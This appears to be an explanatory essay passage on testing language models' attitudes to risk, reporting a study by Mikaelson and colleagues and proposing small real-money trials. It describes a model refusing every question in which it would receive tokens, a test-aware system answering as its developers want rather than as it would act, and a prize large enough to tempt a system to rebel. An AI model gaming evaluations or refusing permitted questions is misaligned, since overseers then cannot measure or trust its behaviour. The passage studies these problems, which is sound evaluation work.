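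People often become more cautious when experimenters pay out real money. Mikaelson and colleagues found a similar shift when they told models that worthless tokens would determine something that mattered, such as processor time or a payment to a person. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change, 18 of them towards the sure amount. The consequences were fictional, so the result shows how models respond to a description of stakes. Models may have learned that response from human writing.

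Newer models may also take less account of the description. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other language models classify the reasoning behind choices in realistic scenarios and in some of the token questions. Among answers that picked the option with the higher expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario was higher for the newer model in all seven families they compared. For the GPT models, it rose from 35% to 93%. If a model ignores the story and uses only the numbers, a more dramatic story won't show how it would behave in such a situation.

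Some models refuse to answer such questions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every question in which it would receive the tokens itself, even when the tokens were worthless. It refused a question about its own autonomy in 89% of attempts when the prompt listed the gamble first, but in 1% when the sure option came first. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore left it out of their main analysis. The answers it did give could be misleading because they come only from wordings that happened to avoid a refusal.

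A capable system might also recognize that it is being tested. If a risk-averse system cooperates in 95% of test questions and a risk-neutral one in 2%, each "Cooperate" answer multiplies the odds that the system is risk-averse rather than risk-neutral by almost 50. But a risk-neutral system that knows its developers want it to cooperate might do so in 90% of questions. Each "Cooperate" answer then multiplies those odds by only about 1.06, and asking about larger sums doesn't help.

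Small real stakes would be a better starting point. Developers could give a system an account that it can spend from, let it choose between gambles worth a few dollars, and pay out what it wins. They could then compare these choices with the ones it makes when the same gambles are hypothetical. If the choices differed at $10, its hypothetical answers about $10 million would deserve little trust. If they matched, developers could raise the real sums step by step, but they would have to stop long before the prize was large enough to tempt a system to rebel.
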